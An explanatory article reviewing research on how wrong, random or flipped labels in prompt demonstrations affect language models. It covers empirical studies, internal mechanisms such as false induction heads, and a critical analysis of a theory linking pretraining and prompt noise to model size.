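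A better test is to tell the model how the examples were chosen. Suppose a page has 30 reviews of a film, 3 of them favourable, and unhappy viewers are ten times as likely as happy ones to post there. The ratio of favourable to unfavourable reviews is 1 to 9. Multiplying the favourable side by ten to correct for the difference in posting rates gives 10 to 9, so about 53% of viewers liked the film. A model that is told about this difference and still reports that the public hates the film has made a mistake. Even an ideal reasoner could not work out the 53% from the reviews alone.

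## When do wrong examples in the prompt mislead a model?

The best-known early study of wrong labels in prompts found that they did very little harm, but later studies found losses of tens of points. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the models, the tasks, the number of examples, and whether the wrong labels were random or systematically flipped.

### Random labels at almost no cost

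Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion weights on 26 sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations, labelled either correctly or at random from the possible answers. Nearly all the models scored 0 to 5 points lower with random labels. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

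When a task has two possible answers, a random label is right half the time, so about eight of the 16 demonstrations were still correct. Min and colleagues therefore also tried prompts in which every label was wrong. These prompts lowered the classification score of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, by nearly 10 points, but it still did better than with no demonstrations. In multiple choice, it kept 97% of the improvement from correct demonstrations.

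To find out what the demonstrations contributed, the researchers changed other parts of them. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Even 16 wrong verdicts in the film-review prompt would therefore show that the inputs are film reviews and that the allowed answers are "positive" and "negative", which may be almost all the model needs if it can already judge a review.

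Two features of the experiment probably made the losses smaller. The researchers used each model in two ways, called direct and channel:

direct: choose the label y with the highest P(y | x)

channel: choose the label y with the highest P(x | y)

The direct method, which is the usual one, compares how probable "positive" and "negative" are as the next token after the review. The channel method gives the model each label and compares how probable the review is after it. Later work found that wrong labels do less harm with the channel method. Several of the models also did little better than guessing on many classification tasks with the direct method, even when the labels were correct, so wrong labels could hardly lower their accuracy.

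### An average that hides large losses

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the experiment with the direct method on 17 classification tasks, using GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion weights. They varied the share of correct labels, s, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy, y:

y = β₀ + β₁s

The slope β₁ is the model's sensitivity to label errors. It averaged 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for every additional 1% of labels that were wrong. At that rate, making half the labels wrong lowers accuracy by about 15 points, and making all of them wrong lowers it by about 31. The slope varied greatly between tasks, from slightly below zero to 0.815 for detecting hate speech. On that task, GPT-J's accuracy with entirely wrong labels was as much as 80 points lower than with correct ones.

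A skewed sample may explain part of that extreme result. If most of the demonstrations are harmless posts, flipping every label also changes the majority label from "not hate" to "hate", and a model that favours common labels will change its answers for that reason alone. Yoo and colleagues checked this by balancing the labels on several imbalanced tasks. Sensitivity fell but still averaged 0.189 for GPT-NeoX and 0.308 for GPT-J, so the pairing of texts with labels mattered too.

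They also measured how much of the benefit of demonstrations depends on correct labels:

label effect = (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − zero-shot accuracy)

Suppose a model scores 90% with correct labels, 84% with random labels and 70% with no demonstrations. Correctly labelled demonstrations raise the score by 20 points, and randomizing the labels removes 6 of those points. So 30% of the benefit comes from the labels being right, and the other 70% comes from things that random labels preserve, such as the format and the list of possible answers.

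The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Yoo and colleagues found low sensitivity to wrong labels mainly on tasks that the models could hardly do, and averaging these with easier tasks makes label noise look harmless. Sensitivity also depended on the prompt. It was lower with the channel method, a detailed task description, and contextual calibration (the correction based on an empty question). It was higher with more demonstrations, because each one, right or wrong, gives the model more evidence about the rule.

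### Models that follow the flipped labels

Flipped labels, unlike random ones, contain a rule that a model can follow. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped a growing share of the labels in prompts for six tasks with two possible answers, using 16 demonstrations per answer. They scored the models against the correct answers, so a score well below 50% shows that a model followed the flipped labels.

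When every label in the prompt examples was flipped, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. It would have scored 9.7% if it had reversed all its answers. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. The GPT-3 models fell only to the level of guessing, and small models in general changed their answers little. Wei and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to override a label's usual meaning as they get larger. Shi and colleagues have a theory that tries to explain this pattern, and they ran their own flipped-label tests on Llama models.

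The evidence about size is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights, but Wei and colleagues classed it as "small" because it behaved like the small ones. OpenAI has not published the size of text-davinci-002. The fairest comparison is among the three PaLM models, which differ in size (8, 62 and 540 billion weights) but were otherwise trained the same way.

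Instruction tuning can also protect a model from wrong examples, but it doesn't always. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored below random guessing, even when all the labels were flipped. But text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, followed the flipped labels more closely than any PaLM model did.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* that Llama and Falcon models, too, usually did significantly worse with flipped labels when they did better than guessing with the normal ones. They averaged each result over 100 random sets of demonstrations.

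### Can small models reverse a label's meaning?

In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar claims that models with 1 to 12 billion weights can't learn flipped labels from a prompt. The main evidence is that the "override rate", the share of answers that match both the correct label and the flipped one, was zero in every experiment. But flipping always changes the label, so no answer can match both, and the rate would be zero for any model.

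The study's accuracy figures are more informative. These are some of its results for film reviews:

| Model | No demonstrations (%) | 8 correct (%) | 1 flipped (%) | 8 flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 90.5 | 91.9 | 78.5 | 37.4 |
| Same, instruction-tuned | 90.4 | 92.5 | 86.6 | 47.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 92.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 52.1 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 48.9 | 84.2 | 84.0 | 66.9 |
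| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 94.1 | 90.7 | 87.0 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 89.6 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 63.0 |

With only two possible answers, every wrong answer agrees with the flipped labels, so the first Llama model followed them for 62.6% of the reviews after only eight demonstrations. That is far from a full reversal, but it contradicts the claim that small models can't override a label's meaning. The model's accuracy was also still falling steeply, from 66.4% with four flipped demonstrations to 37.4% with eight. Wei and colleagues used 32 demonstrations, so the newer models might have followed the flipped labels more often with a prompt that long.

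Size explains little of the variation in this table. A Llama model with 8 billion weights fell below 50%, while GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not, even with four times as many flipped demonstrations. Among the three Gemma models, the middle-sized one followed the flipped labels least often. The two Llama models differ only in instruction tuning, and the tuned one followed the flipped labels less often, as Flan-PaLM did compared with PaLM.

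A wrong demonstration can improve a model's accuracy. The smallest Gemma model did no better than guessing without demonstrations, but a single wrongly labelled one raised its accuracy to 84.0%. When the instruction-tuned Llama model had to judge whether two questions meant the same thing, it scored 40.6% without demonstrations, 71.6% with eight wrongly labelled ones and 78.4% with eight correct ones. A model that does badly without demonstrations may gain more from seeing the task than it loses from the wrong labels. On film reviews, most of the models had little to gain, so the flipped labels mainly did harm.

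Following flipped labels is sometimes correct. A user looking for complaints might use "positive" to mean that a complaint is present, as in a medical test. Every label will then look flipped, but the model should follow them. Wei and colleagues therefore treat following flipped labels as an ability. If the user has instead confused two codes in a spreadsheet, following the labels is a failure. The demonstrations alone don't distinguish the two cases, so a user who gives labels an unusual meaning should explain it in the instructions.

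### Recognising a task and learning a new rule

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explain much of the disagreement by distinguishing two ways a model can use demonstrations. In task recognition, the model uses the demonstrations to identify a familiar task, then applies what it learned in pretraining. In task learning, it learns a new rule from how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels.

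In task recognition, the pairing makes no difference. If the 16 reviews are x₁ to x₁₆ and the verdicts are y₁ to y₁₆, the model would give the same answer to a new review x if someone shuffled the verdicts:

P(y | x, the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ)) = P(y | x, all the xᵢ, all the yᵢ)

Pan and colleagues measured the two abilities with three kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Label after "A warm, funny film with a perfect ending" | Ability the model can use |
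|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | Recognition and learning |
| Random | positive or negative, chosen at random | Recognition only |
| Abstract | 0 or 1, with the same code for all favourable reviews | Learning only |

The abstract prompts also left out the instructions. The codes were reassigned for each prompt because models tend to associate 0 with "negative".

One study tested GPT-3, Llama and OPT models with 350 million to 175 billion weights on 16 classification tasks. Accuracy with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of demonstrations, but accuracy with abstract labels rose with both. With random labels and eight demonstrations, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points. Small models usually did worse with abstract labels than with random ones, but the largest did much better with abstract labels once they had 32 demonstrations.

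This explains why Min and colleagues found such small drops in performance. Most of their models had 13 billion weights or fewer and saw 16 demonstrations, so they relied mainly on recognition, which wrong labels barely affect. Larger models learn more from how the demonstrations pair inputs with labels, so correct labels help them more and wrong ones can hurt them more.

But a model that can learn a new rule won't necessarily abandon an old one. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, the largest GPT-3 model did as well with abstract labels as with correct ones after 16 demonstrations. When Wei and colleagues gave the same model 32 flipped labels, its accuracy fell only to chance. Instruction tuning made PaLM better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" but less likely to follow flipped ones. Whether a model follows flipped labels depends on both how well it learns from the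 prompt and how strongly it associates the label words with their usual meanings.

A simple calculation shows how the two could combine. Suppose that, without demonstrations, a model gives odds of 9 to 1 that a warm review is "positive", and that each flipped demonstration multiplies those odds by 0.8. After eight flipped demonstrations, the odds are about 1.5 to 1, so the model still answers correctly. After 16, they are about 4 to 1 in favour of "negative". A model that started with odds of 99 to 1 would still answer "positive" after 16, with odds of nearly 3 to 1. If half the labels are correct and each correct one multiplies the odds by 1.25, the effects cancel out and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Real models may not weigh evidence this neatly, but the calculation reproduces the main pattern, in which random labels do little harm and flipped labels do more as they accumulate.

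Pan and colleagues are cautious about the distinction between recognizing a task and learning a new one. A model that appears to learn a new rule might be matching the demonstrations to a pattern from its pretraining, such as sentiment with the labels swapped, which would be an advanced form of recognition. They also studied only classification. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, nevertheless found the distinction useful for tracking how models develop. The two abilities competed during pretraining, and stronger competition was associated with worse in-context learning.

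### When no demonstration has a sensible label

Random labels usually come from the list of real answers, but Liu also tried labels from outside it. Liu labelled descriptions of animals "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" or "orb", in no consistent pattern. Four models then put 42% to 67% of their probability on those five words. When the description fitted a dog, they put less than 0.2% on "dog".

Liu interprets this as evidence that models treat the labels in a prompt as a complete list of allowed answers. That agrees with the drop in performance Min and colleagues found when they replaced the labels with random English words. But it is less clear that the models made a mistake, since a careful person might also answer with a nonsense word if every example ended in one. The results for real labels are better evidence of a failure, because models often missed the dogs when "dog" was merely absent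 from the examples.

Even random labels from the right list can lower accuracy. With four animals to choose from, Pythia-1B, a small open model, scored 78% with balanced, correct labels and 46% with random ones. A Llama model of similar size lost only 5 points, from 78% to 73%. A random label is wrong three-quarters of the time when there are four possible answers, but only half the time when there are two, so results from two-answer tasks may understate the harm.

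### How the wrong answer forms inside a model

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) examines where wrong labels take effect by giving 11 models up to 40 demonstrations on 14 classification tasks. Some prompts had only correct labels, while others had labels swapped according to a fixed rule. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with swapped labels than with correct ones. It was 15 points lower with random labels and 12 points lower when half the labels were correct and half were swapped.

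Wrong labels could lower a model's accuracy because the model copies them or because they confuse it. Tasks with three or more answers can separate these explanations, because the exchange rule predicts one particular wrong answer. After 40 demonstrations, GPT-J gave that answer about twice as often as it had without any, so copying was a cause. With fewer demonstrations, confusion may matter more. In the *Semantic Anchors* experiments, the instruction-tuned Llama model sorted news stories into four topics after eight wrongly labelled examples. It gave the topic predicted by the rule 20.8% of the time, slightly more than the 18.7% expected if its errors had been spread evenly over the three wrong topics. The other two wrong topics together made up 35.3% of its answers.

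Halawi and colleagues then read the models' provisional answers using the logit lens, which converts the numbers from an intermediate layer into next-token probabilities, as the model normally does only after its last layer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the labels in the prompt were right or wrong. After a certain depth, accuracy kept rising with correct labels but fell with wrong ones. In GPT-J, this split occurred between layers 13 and 14 of 28 on nearly every task.

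The researchers call the fall "overthinking", because the model's provisional answer is better than its final one. When they switched off everything after layer 16 in GPT-J, accuracy with wrong labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%. Stopping a model early is therefore a possible remedy. The accuracy gap between correct and wrong labels was already 16 points at layer 16, which means much of the damage had happened by then.

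Switching off only the attention heads in the later layers helped GPT-J almost as much as removing those layers entirely. This suggested that some heads were looking back at the wrong labels and copying them. Halawi and colleagues searched for such heads by scoring how much attention each one paid to the labels of similar examples:

score = attention to labels of examples in the same class − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

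Suppose the last review in the film prompt is favourable. A head scores 0.5 if it puts 0.6 of its attention on the verdicts of the other favourable reviews and 0.1 on those of the unfavourable ones. If the verdicts are flipped, that head attends mostly to the word "negative".

The five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, strongly raised the probability of the wrong labels they attended to. Switching them off closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct labels and prompts with wrong ones, and did little harm when the labels were correct. Switching off five random heads had no such effect. The researchers had chosen the heads using a toy task about vegetables, sports and animals, so the effect on 14 other tasks suggests that the same heads copy many kinds of labels. The researchers called them false induction heads, after the induction heads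 that continue a repeated pattern in text.

These heads explain only part of the gap, since more than 60% of it remained. Removing the late attention heads raised GPT-J's accuracy with wrong labels by 10 points but lowered GPT-NeoX's by slightly less than 1. In Pythia-1B, Liu found that replacing the output of just four heads with their output from a balanced prompt removed 87.6% of the effect of one-sided labels. But switching off heads that promoted the wrong label did not reduce the effect, apparently because other parts of the model compensated.

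### Why a wrong label can leave the answer unchanged

Copying heads help explain why wrong labels mislead a model, but not why it so often answers correctly anyway. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2024) suggests part of the answer from experiments on Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights. It divides the process into three steps:

1. The model condenses each review into the numbers for the token just before its verdict, such as the colon in "Verdict:".
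2. Attention heads copy this summary into the numbers for the verdict itself, so that they represent both the review and the word "positive" or "negative".
3. For the new review, later heads look for verdicts whose attached reviews are similar and copy the information they find there.

The number of heads doing the copying in the second step hardly changed when the researchers replaced a correct label with an incorrect one, so the model doesn't filter out wrong labels at this stage. For example, when "A warm, funny film with a perfect ending" is labelled "negative", the label carries a summary of a favourable review along with the meaning of "negative".

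That mixture could explain why the models Min and colleagues tested tolerated wrong labels. When the later heads copy from this demonstration, they copy evidence of a warm review along with the wrong verdict, and the evidence partly offsets the verdict. The same account could also explain recency bias. The model's summaries of two reviews are more alike when the reviews are close together in the prompt, so the search in the third step favours the most recent demonstrations.

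Some false demonstrations seem to require the model to find the right answer before it gives the wrong one. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the prompt is one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5. Models first did the ordinary addition, then added one to the result. The study compares this with the results of Halawi and colleagues, where a truthful provisional answer turns into a false one. It also found two further groups of heads that help process false demonstrations, which may explain some of the effect that the false induction heads do not.

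The middle layers' correct provisional answers are only limited evidence that the model knew the right answer. When Halawi and colleagues labelled film reviews "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative", again with the labels swapped, the middle layers did no better than guessing. Their provisional answers to the original version were right because the model already associated the word "positive" with favourable reviews. When a label has no familiar meaning, the model can infer its meaning only from the wrong demonstrations.

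### Errors in reasoning and free text

The wrong answers discussed so far have been single labels. In chain-of-thought prompting, a demonstration also contains the reasoning that leads to the answer, and that reasoning can contain errors too. For example, a worked solution about the price of cinema tickets might include the irrelevant fact that the cinema opened in 1931, or the false statement that 3 × 8 = 26.

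Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?*, tested both kinds of error. Compared with clean reasoning, irrelevant steps lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.4% to 19.8%, and inaccurate steps by 2.2% to 40.4%. The largest losses were far above the 0 to 5 points that Min and colleagues reported for random labels, although the models and tasks differed. One plausible reason is that a label is only one of a short list of answers, while worked reasoning shows the model a procedure. As with typing errors in maths problems, a mistake in one step can make the later steps wrong.

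Two common safeguards helped little. In self-correction, the model reviews its own answer. In self-consistency, it solves the problem several times and takes the most frequent answer. This can remove random slips, but not an error that the prompt makes likely in every attempt. Zhou and colleagues had more success when they gave the model one clean worked solution and had it rewrite the noisy ones by comparison. This method requires someone who knows that the clean solution is right.

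Wrong demonstrations also harm tasks where the model writes its answer freely, according to *On the Noise Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Generation* (2024). Min and colleagues could make individual labels wrong while keeping the list of possible answers intact. A question such as "Who wrote this novel?" has no such list, so a wrong answer in a demonstration gives the model less useful information than a wrong label does.

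The study detects suspect demonstrations by their perplexity, which is e raised to the average next-token loss. A wrong answer tends to have a higher perplexity because the model gives it a lower probability, but a correct answer to an unusual question can have a high perplexity too. The method therefore compares each demonstration with others on similar questions. This generally worked better than ranking the whole collection together and took a fifth of the time. It also made models more robust to wrong labels in classification. But when 60% to 90% of the collection is wrong, the comparison no longer works because most of the similar demonstrations are wrong too.

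### Picking up a user's bad habits

People rarely label demonstrations at random, but they do repeat mistakes. Halawi and colleagues give the example of an inexperienced programmer who always uses the wrong name for a command. When a model is given this code to complete, the code resembles a prompt with flipped labels because the error follows a consistent rule.

A model can also copy a more general flaw than one wrong name. Halawi and colleagues cite research on Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, which found that the model was more likely to produce poorly written or insecure code when the user's own code had those faults. The user presumably wanted working, safe code, but the model matched the quality of the code in the prompt as well as its purpose.

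## Does a model fail only when training noise and prompt noise meet?

Wrong labels harm some models much more than others, and in several experiments they harmed the larger models more. Shi and colleagues attribute this to training noise and prompt noise acting together. They argue that a larger model learns more of the unimportant patterns in its training data, and that these patterns later let noise in the prompt affect its answers. By their account, a large model would be as robust as a small one if either kind of noise were absent.

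The proof covers models so simple that the errors can be worked out by hand. It supports the claim about large and small models, but it uses "pretraining noise" in an unusual sense, and it doesn't show that label noise is harmless on its own.

### Film reviews as a regression problem

Suppose that each film review is a list of numbers measuring features such as warmth and length, and that its verdict is a score instead of a word. In each prompt, a hidden rule turns the features into the score:

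y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The model sees M reviews with their scores and must score a new one. The weights w₁, w₂ and so on change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the scored reviews, as in the experiments of Ahuja and Lopez-Paz. Pretraining consists entirely of such prompts, each with N scored reviews, and every training score is exactly right.

The features are chosen so that they don't correlate with one another. The strength of feature k, also called its eigenvalue and written λₖ, is its variance across reviews. Shi and colleagues compare strong features to words such as "positive" and "negative", and weak ones to words such as "even" and "just".

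The model is a single layer of linear attention, which is attention without the softmax. It compares the new review, q, with each demonstration, multiplies each similarity by that demonstration's score, and averages the results:

ŷ = (1/M) Σ yᵢ × similarity(xᵢ, q)

similarity(xᵢ, q) = v₁xᵢ₁q₁ + v₂xᵢ₂q₂ + …

Pretraining sets the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which determine how much each feature counts. Suppose the only feature is warmth, and v = 1. One demonstration has a warmth of 1 and a score of 2, and another has a warmth of −1 and a score of −2. Score times warmth is 2 in both, so the average is 2. A new review with a warmth of 3 therefore gets a score of 2 × 3 = 6, which is correct because every score is twice the warmth.

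### Why a small model learns only the strong features

Shi and colleagues measure a model's size by its rank, r, the number of features it can use. In a real attention head, the number of entries in the query and key vectors limits the rank. A model of rank 2 has to set v to zero for all but two features.

With unlimited demonstrations, the best value of vₖ would be 1/λₖ. With N demonstrations the average is imprecise, so the best value is a little lower. If T is the total strength of all the features, the model that minimises the training error has

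cₖ = λₖvₖ = Nλₖ / ((N + 1)λₖ + T)

for its r strongest features, and cₖ = 0 for the rest. The number cₖ shows how fully the model uses a feature, from 0 (not at all) to nearly 1.

Suppose a task has two strong features with λ = 0.5 and eight weak ones with λ = 0.01, and each training prompt contains 1,000 demonstrations. Then c is 0.997 for the strong features and 0.90 for the weak ones. Learning a feature lowers the mean squared error in training by λₖcₖ, which is 0.498 for a strong feature and 0.009 for a weak one. A model with room for two features therefore learns the strong ones. A model with room for ten learns them all, because even the weak ones lower the training error slightly.

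### How coincidences get into the answer

Suppose the scores in a test prompt depend only on the two strong features. Length, a weak feature, has nothing to do with the score, so the average of score times length would be zero over a very large number of reviews. Among 16 reviews, however, the favourable ones may happen to be longer. The small model ignores length, but the large one treats this coincidence as part of the rule.

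The resulting error takes only a few steps to calculate. Let S be the signal strength, meaning the variance of the correct scores, and let σ² be the variance of the random errors in the demonstrations' scores. For an irrelevant feature, the average of yᵢxᵢₖ over M demonstrations has a variance of (S + σ²)λₖ/M. The model multiplies this average by vₖ and by the new review's own value of the feature, which has a variance of λₖ. The squared error therefore grows by (S + σ²)(λₖvₖ)²/M, and adding this up over all the extra features gives the theorem:

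extra error of the larger model = (1/M) × (S + σ²) × (sum of cₖ² over the extra features)

Shi and colleagues use "input noise" for the part with S and "label noise" for the part with σ². These two kinds of prompt noise add, and their sum is multiplied by a factor that depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

With 16 demonstrations, S = 1 and σ² = 1, a model of rank 10 has the following extra error compared with a model of rank 2:

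| Strength of each of the eight extra features | c | Extra error of the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The large model's mean squared error is 1.12, which is 0.81 higher than the small model's 0.31. A program that gave every review a score of zero would have an error of 1, the variance of the correct scores. With these noisy demonstrations, the large model therefore does worse than a program that ignores the prompt.

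Features with a strength of 0.0001 do almost no harm because the large model barely learns them. The turning point, where c is one half, is near λ = T/N, which is about 0.001 here.

### Are both noises necessary?

The formula for the gap between the models is a product, which is zero if either factor is zero, so it seems to imply that the models differ only when both kinds of noise are present. The next table shows the models' errors with and without extra features in the training data, and with and without errors in the demonstrations' scores. Each prompt again has 16 demonstrations.

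| Strength of extra features | Label noise, σ² | Error, rank 2 | Error, rank 10 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.31 | 1.12 | 0.81 |

The gap between the small and large models vanishes when the training data lacks the extra features, but label noise still raises both models' error from 0.19 to 0.31. The small model's error rises by the same amount when the training data contains those features. A model can therefore fail with only one of the noises present, and Shi and colleagues' claim is about which model fails more.

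For the large model, the two kinds of noise together add more error than the sum of their separate effects. The extra features alone add 0.41 to its error and label noise alone adds 0.12, but together they add 0.94. The interaction, which is the sum of the separate increases minus the joint increase, is (0.41 + 0.12) − 0.94 = −0.41. For the small model, the interaction is practically zero because that model never learned the extra features.

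Half of the gap remains when every label is correct, because "input noise" in this theory is the random variation in which demonstrations are drawn, and it affects any prompt with a limited number of them. Only infinitely many demonstrations would remove it, and the 1/M in the formula would then remove the label noise as well. So the theory has no realistic case in which a prompt contains label noise but no input noise.

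Shi and colleagues describe input noise as misspellings or biased sampling, but neither fits the formula. Adding demonstrations reduces the harm from random sampling but doesn't correct a skewed selection or a misspelt question.

### Weak features are not false text

The formula also gives pretraining noise a narrower meaning than it has elsewhere in this subject. The regression model's training data contains no false statements or wrong scores, although Shi and colleagues suggest thinking of pretraining noise as toxic or harmful web pages. The large model's problem is that it has learned real but weak features that happen to be irrelevant to the test prompt.

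The paper's notation makes this harder to see. The discussion uses ξ for pretraining noise, but in the mathematics ξ is the part of the *test* rule that depends on features the smaller model hasn't learned, and the theorem about the gap sets ξ to zero. The strengths λₖ of the extra features represent the influence of pretraining.

When ξ isn't zero, the large model can be better. Suppose some of the signal comes from the eight weak features, which only the large model has learned. With 16 correctly labelled demonstrations, the full version of the theorem gives the large model the lower error once those features supply more than about 43% of the signal. With a label noise of 1, the threshold rises to about 87%, but 100 demonstrations bring it down to about 13%. A larger model therefore does worse only if its extra knowledge is mostly irrelevant to the task, or if the prompt has too few demonstrations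 to use it.

What would happen if the training scores did contain errors? Repeating the derivation with random errors of variance τ² changes the formula to

cₖ = Nλₖ / ((N + 1)λₖ + T + τ²)

The larger denominator makes c smaller. With τ² = 1, the gap between the two models shrinks from 0.81 to 0.68, and with τ² = 10 it shrinks to 0.22. Random errors in the training scores would therefore make the large model more robust to errors in the prompt, because it would learn to rely less on weak features. This is the opposite of what we would expect if more pretraining noise widened the gap.

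The length of the training prompts matters even more. The large model was trained on prompts with 1,000 demonstrations, where a weak feature is easy to measure, and then tested on prompts with 16. If its training prompts had also contained 16, c for the weak features would have been 0.13 instead of 0.90, and its test error would have been 0.26 instead of 1.12, only 0.016 above the small model's. On their conference poster, Shi and colleagues leave open how to make a model more robust to noise in its prompt. In this simple setting, training the model on prompts as short as the ones it will receive would almost solve the problem.

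### Labels that depend on two features at once

In some tasks, the effect of one feature depends on another, so a rule that adds up features can't describe them. "Boring" usually makes a review unfavourable, for example, but "not boring" makes it favourable. Shi and colleagues model such cases with parity, where every hidden feature is either +1 or −1 and the label is the product of two of them. If a favourable word counts as +1, an unfavourable word as −1, a plain statement as +1 and a negated one as −1, then "not boring" gives (−1) × (−1) = +1, a favourable label.

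There are d features, of which k are important. In most training prompts both relevant features are important, but a small share use other pairs. The model now has several attention heads, and its size is the number of heads. Shi and colleagues set k = 2^a and d = 2^b, and compare a small model with 2(a + 1) heads to a large one with 2(b + 1). They prove that the best small model covers the pairs of important features, while the best large model contains nearly the same heads plus others that cover the remaining pairs.

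At test time, the rule uses two important features. Both models pick up the useful signal equally well, but chance patterns in the other features also enter the calculation. The average squared size of this noise differs by a fixed ratio:

noise in the small model / noise in the large model = (a + 1) / (b + 1)

With two important features out of eight, the small model has 4 heads and the large one has 8, and the small model takes in half as much noise. With four important features out of 1,024, they have 6 and 22 heads, and the small model takes in 3/11 (about 27%) as much noise as the large one.

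The result extends the regression argument to a more complicated kind of rule, but it measures the noise inside the models, not how many answers they get wrong. It also requires prompts about less important features to be very rare in training. How rare depends on γ, which sets how strongly the relevant features correlate with the label. For γ = 0.1, such prompts must make up less than 1.5% of the training data with eight features, and less than one in a million with 1,024.

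The prompt in the parity theorem has no wrong labels either. In their discussion, Shi and colleagues use the set of less important tasks to represent both pretraining noise and label noise, so the theorem can't show what happens when only one is present.

### Flipped labels in Llama models

Shi and colleagues tested the theory on Llama language models with 3, 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, in versions with and without instruction tuning. The models performed five classification tasks with two possible answers, such as judging film reviews. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and they flipped a growing share of the labels. They tested every model on 1,000 prompts per task and repeated each test five times.

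With correct labels, the larger models were more accurate. As the share of flipped labels grew, the larger models lost more accuracy, while the small models' accuracy stayed fairly flat and seldom fell below guessing. The difference was similar or even stronger in the models without instruction tuning. This agrees with what Wei and colleagues found in other model families.

Part of the difference could come from the models' starting accuracy. A large model with 90% accuracy can drop 40 points before it reaches the 50% expected from guessing, while a small one with 60% can drop only 10. But starting accuracy can't explain why large models fell below 50%.

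The theory doesn't explain that pattern well, because its label noise is random, whereas flipping every label is systematic. In the regression model, the predicted score is proportional to the demonstrations' scores, so reversing the sign of all of them turns ŷ into −ŷ at every rank. The small model would follow the flipped labels just as completely as the large one, and more reliably because it has less random error.

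The parity model also fails to match. Its heads come in pairs with opposite weights. Flipping every label swaps the roles of the two heads in each pair, which leaves the final answer unchanged whatever the model's size. The other theoretical model predicts a complete reversal at every size, so neither predicts that a small model will keep its answers while a large one reverses them.

Neither model has a real model's existing association between "positive" and favourable reviews. Without demonstrations, the regression model gives a score of zero, so it has no earlier answer to keep. The small Llama models may have looked robust because they relied on the usual meaning of the labels, not because they filtered out weak features. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* cites other research that attributes resistance to flipped labels to this kind of reliance on pretraining.

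Shi and colleagues also looked for the extra features by attaching an irrelevant sentence from a collection of maths problems to each film review. Using 100 prompts, they measured the attention between the label and each of the two sentences in the last layer of Llama 2. The model with 13 billion weights attended mainly to the review, while the one with 70 billion attended to both sentences. This evidence is closer to the proposed mechanism than the flipped-label test, but it covers only two models and one layer, and attention to a sentence doesn't show that the sentence changed the answer.

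None of these experiments varied the pretraining data, so the Llama results show only how existing models of different sizes respond to flaws in the prompt. To test whether the gap occurs only with pretraining noise, researchers would have to train large and small models on cleaner and noisier text and give all of them the same flawed prompts.

### Does training reach the ideal model?

The theorems describe the best possible model of each size, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how training reaches it. Other research partly addresses this for the regression case. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) cites a proof that training a linear attention layer on regression prompts converges to the optimum. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that, from a particular starting point, such training leaves the feature directions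 fixed and changes only how much each one counts. This is consistent with a model that only adjusts v₁, v₂ and so on.

The rank limit complicates this because it comes from having separate query and key weights, which the derivation merges into one set. According to *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, earlier work has shown that merged and separate weights can learn very differently. A small model might therefore not reach the ideal described in the theorem.

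Real training also uses a limited number of prompts, whereas the regression theorem assumes an unlimited supply. *In-context classification* (Rysmakhanov, Letey and colleagues, 2026) studies linear attention trained on a limited number of prompts, for tasks with two possible labels. Its formula separates noise in the test prompt from errors in the model's weights caused by too little training data. Those errors are a further kind of pretraining noise, which can arise even if all the training data is good. The formula closely matched simulations and fully trained linear models, and softmax attention behaved broadly similarly.

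Wrong labels in training may also matter more when data is limited. *Investigation into In-Context Learning Capabilities of Transformers* (2026) compared flipping labels only among the demonstrations with also flipping the answers to the test questions. With 20% of the demonstrations' labels flipped, the model memorised the wrong labels and still answered new questions perfectly. When 20% of the answers were also wrong, training and validation accuracy stayed near 50% in one setting. With unlimited data, random errors in those answers would not change the best regression model.

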